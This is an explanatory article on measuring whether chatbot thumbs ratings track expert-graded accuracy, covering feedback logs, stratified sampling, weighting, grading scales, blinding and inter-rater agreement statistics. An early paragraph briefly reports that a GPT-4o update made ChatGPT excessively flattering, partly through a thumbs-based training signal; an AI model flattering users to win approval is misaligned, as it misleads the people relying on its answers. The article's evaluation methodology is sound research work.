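# How well thumbs ratings track expert-graded chatbot accuracy, and how to measure it

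## What a thumbs rating records and what an accuracy grade records

Many chatbots show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down icon under each answer. A thumbs rating is a user's click on one of them. Companies collect these clicks cheaply and in large numbers, and use them to monitor a chatbot and improve the model behind it. The positivity rate is the share of thumbs ratings that are thumbs up. A rise in this rate after a new model is released does not by itself show that the model is more accurate, though it is easy to read it that way when people use the product to look things up.

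A company can check whether its thumbs ratings track accuracy only if someone determines which answers were accurate without relying on those ratings. The standard is an expert grade, a judgement of an answer's accuracy by someone qualified in its subject who has not seen the user's rating. Experts are slow and expensive, so it is tempting to use an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers in place of a person. The usefulness of its grades depends mostly on how closely they match the experts' grades.

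What thumbs ratings record also matters because developers can use them to train models. In 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to its GPT-4o model had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said one contributing factor was an additional training signal based partly on thumbs ratings (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*).

### The buttons and the menu behind them

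Frik and colleagues, from a research institute in Berkeley and the online marketplace eBay, inspected 40 products with generative AI features as they stood in March 2025. Thirty-two of them (80%) had some way to give feedback on the AI feature. These were ten dedicated AI tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 16 features inside shops, search engines and other apps, and six of eBay's own features. The proportion is almost the same without eBay's products (26 of 33). The team chose mostly popular, free, English-language products and wanted to collect design patterns rather than estimate how common they are, so the 80% is best read as a sign that most large products let users give feedback on their AI features. eBay funded the work and employs two of the four authors, which is a reason to be careful with the design recommendations but matters less for the count.

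The products typically asked for a yes-or-no vote, most commonly thumbs, often followed by a menu of reasons or a comment box. Almost all of them invited negative feedback, but they invited positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Logs collected this way will contain many explanations of why people disliked an answer and few of why they liked one. This makes the logs less useful for studying accuracy, because a user who is happy with a wrong answer leaves a thumbs up and usually no explanation.

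The meaning of a thumbs rating depends on the product's wording, which is rarely about accuracy. Gemini's buttons read "Good response" and "Bad response", according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. Amazon's guide for interface designers, Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, describes the thumbs as a way for users to report whether a response was helpful. Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant, stores the click as "useful" or "not useful".

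Users can indicate that accuracy influenced their thumbs rating by choosing a reason from a menu. For Amazon Q Business, AWS's *put_feedback* lists twelve reasons, and only two, "factually correct" and "not factually correct", directly concern whether the answer's facts are right. Each record holds one reason, so a user annoyed by an answer that is both wrong and long-winded has to choose between "not factually correct" and "not concise". Counting the "not factually correct" labels will therefore miss some errors that users noticed. Google's help page mentions inaccurate answers as an occasion for feedback, but Gemini users can rate an answer without reading that page or giving a reason.

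Users are not always sure what they are rating. When Frik and colleagues had 24 eBay staff assess existing feedback forms, the staff found it hard to tell the option "irrelevant" from the option "inaccurate". The team also watched 13 eBay customers try a prototype, and the customers disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the content the AI had just produced or to the whole feature. Several thought a thumbs down alone was enough to show that they didn't like the options offered. Both groups were small, and they were looking at shopping tools that mix text with product listings. A plain text answer from a general chatbot probably leaves less confusion about what is being rated, but it leaves just as much about the reason for the rating.

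In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) examined what the design of ChatGPT's feedback buttons encourages users to express, what it discourages and what it rules out. In May 2023 they surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, aiming for people who had given feedback. Of these, 76.0% had clicked a thumb and 29.0% had written a comment. Commenters mainly wanted to contribute to AI development, give feedback on their own use of the tool, or report a fault. By May 2024, clicking thumbs down brought up ready-made categories instead of an open text box. Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the interface favours quick, frequent, individual verdicts on performance and discourages discussion among users.

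The survey's sample does not represent any defined population, and the responses are self-reported. The 76.0% figure is a share of people, so it cannot be used to calculate rating coverage, which is the share of all chatbot answers that receive a thumbs rating. Over three quarters of respondents also said they felt confident in their ability to evaluate systems like ChatGPT, but the survey did not test that ability.

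Cooper and Zafiroglu's most important finding for the question of accuracy is that users could not change a rating after submitting it. A user who discovered a week later that an answer was wrong could not take back the thumbs up. Frik and colleagues found the same restriction in many of the products they inspected two years later. Where this restriction applies, a rating records only what the user thought when they submitted it, usually within moments of reading the answer.

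### What a click leaves in the log

Feedback telemetry is the logged record of ratings and of what users do after an answer. To compare a rating with an expert grade, an analyst also needs the answer, the conversation before it, and the time of the answer. The expert needs the earlier conversation to understand a question like "and the year after that?" The time matters because an answer about who holds an office can be right in March and wrong in May. To compare models, the analyst also needs to know which model version wrote each answer.

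Products differ in how much of this they keep together. For AI Studio, a tool for developers, Google's *Feedback* lists the prompts and responses, uploaded files, the rating, any reason categories and comments, and the model and its parameters, which is nearly everything an accuracy study would need. For Anthropic's commercial products, *Is my data used for model training?* describes storing the entire related conversation, including model settings, for up to five years after a thumbs click. Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with that user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but an analyst may be unable to tell ten dissatisfied users from one user who clicked thumbs down ten times.

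The record for Amazon Q Business contains much less. According to AWS's *PutFeedback*, a request includes identifiers for the application, conversation, message and user, plus the usefulness rating, reason, comment and submission time. It doesn't include the answer text or the model name, so an analyst has to look both up in another log using the message identifier. If that log doesn't keep the model version, the analyst can't separate ratings from before and after an upgrade without knowing the date of the change.

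Even a detailed feedback dataset contains only answers that received feedback. Grading the other answers requires access to the full conversation log.

### Regenerating, copying and correcting

Users also react to answers without rating them, for example by regenerating, copying or correcting them. A behavioural signal is a logged action of this kind. Each of the three is defined more narrowly than it first appears.

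Regeneration means pressing a button that makes the model answer the same input again. Cloudscape's *Response regeneration* (2025) separates this from typing "try again", which the system treats as a new request, so a count of button presses misses users who ask in words. In Cloudscape's design, the new answer replaces the old one, and the system removes any later messages. Experts can grade the replaced answer only if the log keeps it. Pressing the button also doesn't always mean that the user rejected the answer. The menu in Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* offers "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise", and the last two are requests about length.

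In 2023 ChatGPT also asked users who regenerated an answer whether the second answer was better, worse or the same. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 62.9% had ever responded to that question. This response explicitly rates one answer against another, and analysts should keep it separate from the click that regenerated the answer.

A copy event is a logged use of the Copy button. In the metrics for its coding assistant Copilot, GitHub counts a press of that button as acceptance of the suggested code and leaves out copying by keyboard shortcut. The logged number is therefore a minimum, and it may be biased if people who usually use shortcuts differ from other users. The Amazon Q Business record has a field called "messageCopiedAt", but AWS describes it as the time when the feedback was recorded. Anyone planning to use it as a copy signal would first need to check whether it records the time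 of copying or of feedback.

A follow-up correction is a message in which the user tells the chatbot that its previous answer contains an error. It can be hard to distinguish from a message that expresses a change of taste. The instructions for human annotators in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) make a useful distinction, classing incorrect maths, dangerous advice and broken code as objective errors and "Make it shorter" as a personal preference. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) uses a looser rule. It treats a next message that points out errors or irrelevant information as a sign that the answer failed, and a thank-you as a sign of satisfaction. That rule is reasonable for measuring satisfaction, which was the paper's aim, but it conflates inaccuracy with irrelevance, and an irrelevant passage can be true.

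### Five groups of answers

A thumbs rating records roughly how satisfied a user was on reading an answer, while an expert grade records whether the answer is right. The questionnaire in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) separates the two. Participants look at a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds and give their impression of the chatbot. They then learn whether its response was correct and give their impression again. A thumbs click corresponds to the first impression, because most users never learn whether an answer was correct unless they already know the subject or check.

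Suppose a user asks when women in New Zealand won the right to vote. The correct answer is 1893. A plausible wrong answer is 1919, when they gained the right to stand for parliament.

| Group | The chatbot's answer | The user |
|---|---|---|
| Right and liked | 1893, in one sentence | Has the date and clicks thumbs up |
| Right and disliked | 1893, at the end of six paragraphs about suffrage petitions | Wanted only the date and clicks thumbs down |
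| Wrong and liked | 1919, with a clear explanation | Sees no reason to doubt it and clicks thumbs up |
| Wrong and disliked | 1919, with the same explanation | Remembers 1893 from school and clicks thumbs down |
| Unrated | 1893 or 1919 | Reads the answer and closes the window |

An expert would give the two 1919 answers the same grade because they are word for word identical. Their thumbs ratings differ only because one of the users already knew the date. This is a problem for using thumbs ratings to measure accuracy, because people tend to ask about things they do not know.

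The positivity rate can differ widely from the accuracy of the rated answers, though the two would be equal if users liked every right answer and disliked every wrong one. In an invented example of 100 rated answers, 60 are right and liked, 10 are right and disliked, 20 are wrong and liked, and 10 are wrong and disliked. The positivity rate is 80% and the accuracy is 70%. If the model then gets 15 of the 20 wrong but liked answers right, and users like them just as much as before, accuracy rises to 85% but the positivity rate stays at 80%.

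The ratings don't measure how many of the unrated answers are correct. These answers may or may not resemble the rated ones, and the only way to find out is to have experts grade some of them.

### Two tests

A company can check for a link between ratings and accuracy in two ways. It can have experts grade a sample of conversations and compare each grade with the rating the same answer received, which gives a message-level correlation. It can also compare changes in the positivity rate with changes in measured accuracy across several model versions, which gives a version-level correlation.

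Averaging many thumbs ratings can cancel out the noise in individual ones, so the positivity rate may track accuracy from version to version even when single ratings barely do. But if a new version has a warmer tone, or another change that users like in both right and wrong answers, the positivity rate can rise while accuracy stays the same.

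## Choosing which conversations to grade

The message-level test needs expert grades for a sample of answers, and the way a company picks the sample decides what the grades can show. The usual method is stratified sampling, in which analysts divide the log into groups, called strata, and sample each stratum separately. The steps, in order, are:

1. Keep only answers that an expert can check.
2. Choose whether to grade single answers or whole conversations.
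3. Fix one model version and one time window.
4. Sort the answers into strata: thumbs up, thumbs down (split by the reason the user gave) and unrated.
5. Draw a set number of answers at random from each stratum.
6. Record each drawn answer's sampling weight, which is the number of answers in the full log that it stands for.

### Deciding what can enter the sample

Many chatbot answers, such as birthday speeches, are neither right nor wrong, so an expert can't grade them for accuracy. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that nearly 80% of conversations concern practical guidance, information or writing. Including answers that can't be graded would distort the comparison, because they often get positive reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, found that the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's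 chatbot clustered in conversations involving emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Whoever screens the log for gradable answers should do so without seeing the ratings, because they could see a thumbs down beside a vague answer and conclude that it contains a checkable error.

Single answers, graded with the earlier messages as context, are the better default because a thumbs rating belongs to one answer. Some users, though, click at the end to rate the whole exchange. Han and colleagues observed that people often use Love reactions to close a conversation warmly, so the message with the reaction may be "You're welcome!", which the screening removes. A company that sees many such clicks could grade whole conversations instead, counting one as inaccurate if any answer in it contains a serious error. But longer conversations have more chances to contain an error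 and more chances to collect a thumbs down, so the two would be correlated even if users never noticed an error.

Mixing model versions can also create a false link between grades and ratings. If one version is both more accurate and more charming than another, its answers will get better grades and better ratings, even if users of each version can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A short time window also helps, because ratings can shift over time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses conversations with Anthropic's Claude, reports a positivity rate of 75.7% in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, with 42,857 ratings in each month. If a company keeps rated conversations longer than unrated ones, as Anthropic does, analysts need to draw the unrated sample before those conversations are deleted.

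### How few answers get a rating

Published figures for the share of answers that users rate run from under 0.001% to about 4%, but they count different things. The lowest comes from *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (Shou, Bo and colleagues, 2020), which counted clicks on the feedback links under a search engine's answer boxes. Han and colleagues counted only Love reactions, which require a long press on the message. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted only dislikes in a Chinese AI assistant. The share of answers with any kind of rating could be higher in both products. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) counted thumbs up and thumbs down together for Cider Chat, a coding assistant inside Google, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023)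 did the same for Meta's research chatbot BlenderBot 3.

| Study | Feedback counted | Share of answers | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shou and colleagues | Any click on a feedback link | Under 0.001% | Not reported |
| Han and colleagues | Love reactions | About 0.1% | Not reported |
| Hong and colleagues | Dislikes | Not reported | 0.16% |
| Nam and colleagues | Both thumbs | About 0.6% | About 2% |
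| Xu and colleagues | Both thumbs | About 4% | 19% |

It would be optimistic to assume that users will rate more than 1% of a commercial chatbot's answers. Au (2026), in *Feedback mechanisms are terrible data sources*, draws on two decades of collecting product feedback and estimates that people typically respond to a fraction of 1% of the prompts they see.

Asking every user for a score can raise the response rate, though not reliably. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) reports that customers rated 16.2% of Samsung's live chats with human agents. In the 2017 Alexa Prize, a contest for chatbots on Amazon's Echo devices, users rated fewer than half of the conversations, according to *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020). But *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports a response rate of only about 0.6% for a survey inside a product.

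If users rate 0.6% of answers, a simple random sample of 2,000 answers would contain about 12 rated ones. Nam and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared thumbs ratings with the sentiment of users' next messages. Their sample of 372 users was large enough to describe the tool's users to within 5 percentage points, and those users had exchanged about 36,000 messages with the tool, but only 32 turns had both a rating and a next message with clearly positive or negative sentiment.

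### Who rates, and when

Rated answers are unlikely to be typical, though grading only those would be cheaper and some products make it the easiest option. The feedback tab in Adobe's *Guides Knowledge AI*, for example, lists every rated answer beside its question and leaves out the unrated ones.

In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of ChatGPT users, daily users were more likely than others to have clicked a thumb, but the association was weak (Cramér's V = 0.166, on a scale from 0 to 1). Among the 78 respondents who had given no feedback of any kind, the most common reason was not knowing that they could (34.6%).

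People also rate more when they feel strongly. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) describes this as a general pattern in online reviews. Au describes it in product feedback, and adds that some users click by accident or misread the scale. The State of Indiana analysed fewer than 100 responses about its Ask Indiana chatbot and classed 41% as positive, 46% as negative and 13% as neutral. That fits the pattern but is weak evidence for it, since a chatbot that either finds the right page or fails completely would leave few users neutral, whether or not they responded. A survey of music listeners in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) is better evidence because it asked people how they decide. In that survey, 64.85% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it, and most rated songs they loved more often than songs they felt neutral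 about.

Ratings skew negative in some products and positive in others, so no standard correction could fit both. Shou and colleagues found 17 negative clicks for every positive one, while about three quarters of the ratings in *Who's in Charge?* were positive.

Park and colleagues tried to estimate how satisfied customers were when they left no rating, by training a neural network on the Samsung chats that had ratings and using it to predict ratings for the rest. Of the customers who rated, 79.7% were neutral or satisfied, against a predicted 45.5% of those who didn't. The second figure is reliable only if customers who left no rating but wrote like dissatisfied raters were also dissatisfied. Another approach is to count a missing rating as a bad sign. *Designing Optimal Binary Rating Systems* (2018) cites work by Nosko and Tadelis in which this made ratings of online sellers more informative.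 That approach would fail for a chatbot whose users rate only 0.6% of answers, because it would mark more than 99% of answers as bad.

These differences do more damage when coverage is low. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* defines non-response bias as the average for the whole population minus the average for those who responded. If r is the response rate, this equals (1 − r) times the gap between non-respondents and respondents, so when r is 0.6%, the bias is 99.4% of the gap. Researchers often ignore this problem, even where ratings matter a great deal. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reviewed 421 studies that analysed students' ratings of teaching and found that only 22 discussed or analysed non-response bias.

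### Strata and weights

Suppose a month's log holds one million checkable answers from one model version, with 0.6% coverage. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Stratum | Answers in log | Graded | Sampling weight | Wrong among graded | Estimated wrong in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 4,000 | 400 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Thumbs down, "not factually correct" | 500 | 250 | 2 | 175 | 350 |
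| Thumbs down, other or no reason | 1,500 | 300 | 5 | 90 | 450 |
| Unrated | 994,000 | 1,000 | 994 | 80 | 79,520 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,950 | | 385 | 80,720 |

The sampling weight is the number of answers in the stratum divided by the number graded. Multiplying each wrong answer by its weight and adding up gives 80,720 wrong answers, or 8.1% of the log. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) gives the equivalent formula for an average, where N is the size of the log, N_h the size of stratum h and p_h the error share among its graded answers:

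estimated error share = Σ (N_h / N) × p_h

This estimate is unbiased if the draw within each stratum is random. Without the weights, the error share would be 385 divided by 1,950, or 19.7%, which is biased because thumbs-down answers make up a much larger share of the sample than of the log. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) provides an extreme example of such uneven sampling. Its sample had 25 sales conversations that ended in a purchase and 35 that did not, so purchases made up 42% of the sample but about 0.5% of the 59,316 conversations in the log.

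If experts grade only rated answers, users appear to flag two thirds of errors, because 800 of the estimated 1,200 wrong answers among those in the same table have a thumbs down. Once the unrated answers are included, users flag 800 of 80,720 errors, or 1%. Grading more rated answers wouldn't correct this. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works out what graded outputs establish about ungraded ones if nothing else is known. By that reasoning, if experts graded all 6,000 rated answers and no others, the number of wrong answers in the log could be anything from 1,200 to 995,200.

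How to divide the experts' time depends on the purpose. For the most precise estimate of overall accuracy, *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* recommends larger samples from strata that are larger and have more varied scores. In the example, this would put about 99% of the grades into the unrated stratum and leave roughly 15 for all the rated answers, too few to compare thumbs up with thumbs down. A reasonable compromise is to grade a few hundred answers from each rated stratum and more from the unrated one. Most of the uncertainty still comes from the unrated stratum, where the 8% error rate has a margin of about 1.7 percentage points either way, or nearly 17,000 answers.

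Splitting the unrated stratum further by LLM judge scores can narrow that margin. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes a design in which automatic scores guide the sampling but only human grades enter the estimate. With this design, a poor LLM judge would make the strata less useful but would not bias the estimate.

Weighting also requires knowing how many conversations are in each stratum. If support staff forward 50 striking complaints, nobody knows how many similar answers the log contains, so those 50 can illustrate errors but can't be counted in an error share. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark made from real long-term conversations, similarly calculates rates only from a sample that mirrors the traffic. That sample has just 40 messages that depend on memory of earlier conversations, and the benchmark adds a separate set of 364 such messages for comparisons.

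### How many answers to grade

The usual formula for the sample size is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected error share, d is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For an error share near 10%, measured to within 3 percentage points, it gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 graded answers. This is the number for one stratum, so a company that wants the same precision in four strata needs four such samples. The number grows as the error share approaches 50%. At 30% or 70%, the same margin takes about 896 answers.

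A sample of 896 is larger than the "not factually correct" stratum, which has only 500 answers. When a sample includes much of a stratum, analysts can apply a finite-population correction, dividing n by 1 + (n − 1)/N, where N is now the size of the stratum. This reduces 896 to about 321. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) uses a margin-of-error formula with the same kind of correction for an audit of 1,000 records out of 19,405.

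### When a few users supply most of the ratings

The formula counts every answer as separate evidence, which is doubtful if one user asks about the same tax rule all month and clicks thumbs down on the same mistake 30 times. Heavy raters probably exist. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 400 people answered a question about how often they used the thumbs, and 53.3% of them said at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Since coverage is usually below 1%, either a small group does much of the clicking or people overstate how often they click.

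The design effect measures how much larger the sample must be. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the statistician Leslie Kish's formula for it, 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where ρ is the correlation between grades of answers to the same user and n̄ is the average number of graded answers per user. When some users have far more graded answers than others, n̄ should instead be calculated by assigning each answer its user's total number of graded answers and averaging those totals over all answers.

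In a sample of 400 thumbs-down answers, ten users might supply 30 each and another 100 users one each. The average per user is 3.6 answers, but the average answer comes from a user who supplied 22.75. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 21.75, or 5.35, so the 400 answers carry about as much information as 75 from different users. Matching the precision of 384 independent answers would take about 2,050 answers, and the additional ones would have to come from new users with the same mix of heavy and light raters.

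A company doesn't always need the larger number, because a random draw of 384 answers describes the answers in that log to within 3 points, however few users received them. The design effect matters when the company wants to generalise to other users, such as next month's, or when it samples users first and then takes several answers from each. *GYROval* cites a related result by Abadie and colleagues, that the need to adjust for clusters depends on how analysts drew the sample as well as on how similar members of a cluster are.

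Grading thousands of answers to ten people would waste the experts' time, so a cap of, say, two graded answers per user in each stratum spreads the grading over more users. The weights must reflect the cap. If a user has 30 thumbs-down answers and experts grade two, each graded answer represents 15. For the margin of error, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat a user's answers as a single observation if their grades always agree and as separate observations if their grades are unrelated. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, instead resamples whole clusters at random, and here each cluster would be one user's answers. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors, because the standard errors tend to be too small with fewer. All of these methods require a record of which answers went to the same user, but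 a random code can replace the user's identity.

### Permission to read the conversations

Unrated conversations are the most important stratum to include, but they may also be the ones a company has the weakest permission to read. Clicking a thumb in Claude shares the conversation with Anthropic as feedback, and users who don't click haven't made that choice.

Hong and colleagues used logs from an opt-in programme whose members let the company use their conversations for research and service improvement, and removed identifying details before analysis. BlenderBot 3's terms also allowed research use, and Meta removed personal details before paid annotators read the messages. Opting in gives clear permission but adds a second source of self-selection, since people who join may ask different questions and rate more often. Analysts can check for this without reading anyone's messages by comparing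 rating coverage and the positivity rate between members and other users. The sampling weights should count only members' answers, because only those could have been selected for expert grading.

Removing personal details can also make an answer impossible to check. A drug dose may be right for a healthy 30-year-old and wrong for a 75-year-old with kidney disease, so an expert can't grade the answer if software has deleted the age and the illness. Replacing an exact age with a range would often protect the user well enough and keep the answer checkable. Automated analysis doesn't require people to read the conversations. Chatterji and colleagues, for example, used a privacy-preserving automated pipeline to classify ChatGPT conversations by topic. A company could use a similar pipeline to find checkable answers, but experts would still have to read those answers to grade them.

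Users may also think they have withdrawn a rating when the company still holds it. Frik and colleagues found products in which a second click emptied the filled thumb icon, with no explanation of whether this cancelled the feedback. Asked what the empty icon would mean, some participants assumed a glitch and others worried that the product had not recorded their feedback. A cautious company would treat the second click as a withdrawal and leave the conversation out, unless the user had otherwise agreed to research use.

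## Having experts grade accuracy

Expert grades can be used to test thumbs ratings only if the experts grade accuracy alone. If experts, like users, mark answers down for being too short or too cold, the grades and the ratings will agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

*Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, October 2026) is a useful example because it collected user ratings, physicians' grades and an LLM judge's grades for the same chatbots. In this German study, patients with rheumatic diseases could use ten chatbots, each built on the German clinical guideline for one disease. The chatbots gave 6,291 answers over five months. The LLM judge graded all of them, and two rheumatologists graded a random sample of 100.

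### Writing the grading scale

The German team adapted its scales from *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2025). Three clinicians graded 85 chatbot answers from 1 to 3 on separate scales, including correctness, completeness, safety and "patient-readiness", which covers clarity and empathy. They agreed most on correctness (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement) and least on how well an answer fitted the individual patient (0.40). A single overall score would have combined their most and least reliable judgements.

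It could also have hidden which qualities differed between models. In *Patient- and clinician-based evaluation of large language models for patient education*, clinicians graded answers from five language models about radiotherapy for prostate cancer. The models differed significantly in relevance and completeness but not in correctness.

A scale for a general chatbot could look like this:

| Scale | 3 | 2 | 1 |
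|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | No false statements | False statements, but none that would mislead the reader about the question | At least one false statement that would mislead the reader about the question |
| Completeness | Covers what the question calls for | Leaves out something useful | Leaves out something essential |
| Tone | Clear and considerate | Brusque or hard to follow in places | Rude or confusing |
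| Safety | No foreseeable harm from following it | Possible minor harm | Possible serious harm |

Testing whether thumbs ratings track accuracy requires only the correctness grade. The other scales give experts a separate place to record problems other than errors. For example, an answer that gives the usual adult maximum for paracetamol, 4 grams in 24 hours, is correct. But it is incomplete if it doesn't mention that some people with liver disease should take less, and it may be unsafe for those people.

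Wilhelmi and colleagues describe the lowest correctness grade as reflecting major errors with potential for harm, which mixes correctness with safety. It is unclear how to grade an answer that gets a harmless fact completely wrong under that description. The LLM judge's grades also fit the description poorly, since 6.0% of the answers were incorrect by its grades but only 0.2% were potentially unsafe.

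Experts also need to know what to check an answer against. According to one of the German chatbots, no JAK inhibitor (a type of anti-inflammatory drug) was specifically approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a disease of the spine. That matched the guideline, which was out of date. A user commented that two such drugs, Rinvoq and Xeljanz, are approved. The study therefore graded correctness separately from agreement with the guideline. The right standard for testing thumbs ratings is what was true when the user read the answer.

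Refusals need their own category because an answer like "I can't help with that" makes no factual claim. The German chatbots failed to answer 263 questions (4.2%), and a rheumatologist found that the guideline could have answered 45 of them. The judge graded these refusals with the other answers. Only 6.0% of answers were graded incorrect, so the way the judge treated refusals could noticeably change that share.

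To compare expert grades with thumbs ratings, the company has to convert the correctness scale to yes or no, and it should choose the cut-off before anyone sees the results. In the German study, accuracy was 79.1% if only fully correct answers count and 94.0% if partly correct ones count too. The positivity rate was 92.9%, so users look far too generous under the strict cut-off and about right under the lenient one.

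### What the experts should see

Experts shouldn't see the user's thumbs rating, chosen reason or comment. In the terms used in guidelines for studies of medical tests, the thumbs rating is the test and the expert grade is the reference standard. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* asks researchers to report whether the people setting the reference standard knew the test result, because that knowledge can influence their judgement. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* warns that extra information can produce "high but biased agreement" between a test and its reference standard.

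The experts shouldn't see later messages either. If the user's next message is "No, it was 1893", a conscientious expert would look up the date, but might not look up a date that nobody had challenged. Experts would then find a larger share of the errors in answers that users disliked than in other answers, and the thumbs would appear to track accuracy better than they do.

An analyst can remove the model's name, any LLM judge grade, and everything in the conversation after the answer to be graded. Earlier messages should stay as context. The analyst should also shuffle the strata together, since an expert who receives 250 thumbs-down answers in one batch will soon guess what they have in common.

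Wilhelmi and colleagues had the two rheumatologists grade without seeing each other's grades, and ran the LLM judge only afterwards. They don't report whether the rheumatologists could see the users' likes. That matters little for checking the LLM judge, but it would matter a great deal for comparing the likes with the rheumatologists' grades.

### Two graders and a "cannot tell" option

Experts make mistakes, so at least two should grade each answer independently. A common way to settle disagreements is for the two to discuss them and bring in a third expert when necessary. The two reviewers in *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder*, a systematic review, did this after assessing each study independently. The company should keep the original grades as well as the final ones, because agreement after a discussion shows only that the experts settled their differences,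 and one may simply have deferred to a more senior colleague.

Other ways of handling disagreements are less suitable for this test. Hao and colleagues averaged their clinicians' grades, which works for describing a chatbot's overall quality but can leave an answer halfway between correct and incorrect. Wilhelmi and colleagues kept both physicians' grades without settling on a final one. They also counted how often the LLM judge matched at least one physician, which is lenient because the judge has two chances to match whenever the physicians disagree.

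Experts should also be able to answer "cannot tell". In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues studied what happens when graders must pick one option although several are reasonable. People and LLM judges may resolve the ambiguity differently, which distorts the measured agreement between them. The team tested five commercial language models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for ambiguity. They suggest adding a "Maybe" option or letting graders mark every option they find reasonable. Judging toxicity is more subjective than checking most facts, so the effect on accuracy grades is probably smaller.

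When an expert can't tell whether an answer is accurate, it helps to record why. If software has deleted a patient's age from the conversation, a second expert won't be able to grade the answer either. If the question was outside the first expert's field, a specialist in that field may be able to grade it. If the published evidence conflicts, the answer may have no settled grade.

Suppose experts grade 400 thumbs-up answers and find 340 right, 40 wrong and 20 they cannot judge. The error share is between 10%, if all 20 are right, and 15%, if all 20 are wrong. Leaving out those 20 gives 10.5%, but this assumes the chatbot does as well on questions that experts struggle with as on the rest. Researchers often fail to report how they handled such cases. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for studies of test accuracy, includes this item, but *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* found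 that fewer than 20% of 114 radiology studies reported it.

### Measuring agreement between graders

Percentage agreement is the share of answers that both graders gave the same grade. It can be high by chance. If two graders each mark a random 94% of answers correct, they will agree on about 89% of the answers.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by luck. If p_a is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

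kappa = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

For yes-or-no grades, the agreement expected by chance is p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that each grader called correct. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different p_e. Honda and Ohyama (2020) explain in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* that the statistician Kilem Gwet counts chance agreement only where at least one grader is guessing. Two graders agree half the time when one of them guesses, and Gwet approximates the share of guessing by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average of p₁ and p₂. Multiplying this share by one half gives p_e = 2π(1 − π). This is small when nearly all the grades are the same, which is when kappa's p_e is large.

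The table below shows two invented sets of 100 answers with the same percentage agreement.

| | Half the answers correct | Nearly all answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders say correct | 45 | 89 |
| Both graders say incorrect | 45 | 1 |
| Only grader A says correct | 5 | 5 |
| Only grader B says correct | 5 | 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

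When nearly all answers are correct, the agreement expected by chance is 88.7%, so the observed 90% is barely higher and kappa is only 0.11. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) suggests that it might always be appropriate to use AC1 for this reason. In its example, three evaluators sorted 57 clinical trials by whether the trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. They agreed 84.2% of the time, but kappa was only 0.042, while AC1 was 0.881.

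The low kappa does reflect real disagreement, though. The three evaluators found four, zero and six community trials, so they can't have agreed on which trials those were. In the right-hand column of the table, each grader marked six answers as incorrect, but only one answer was marked incorrect by both. This is a serious problem for a test of thumbs ratings, because a thumbs down is supposed to identify incorrect answers. AC1 doesn't reveal the problem, since it would be about 0.87 even if two graders each called a random 94% of answers correct without reading them. A company should therefore report both kappa and AC1, along with the four counts used to calculate them.

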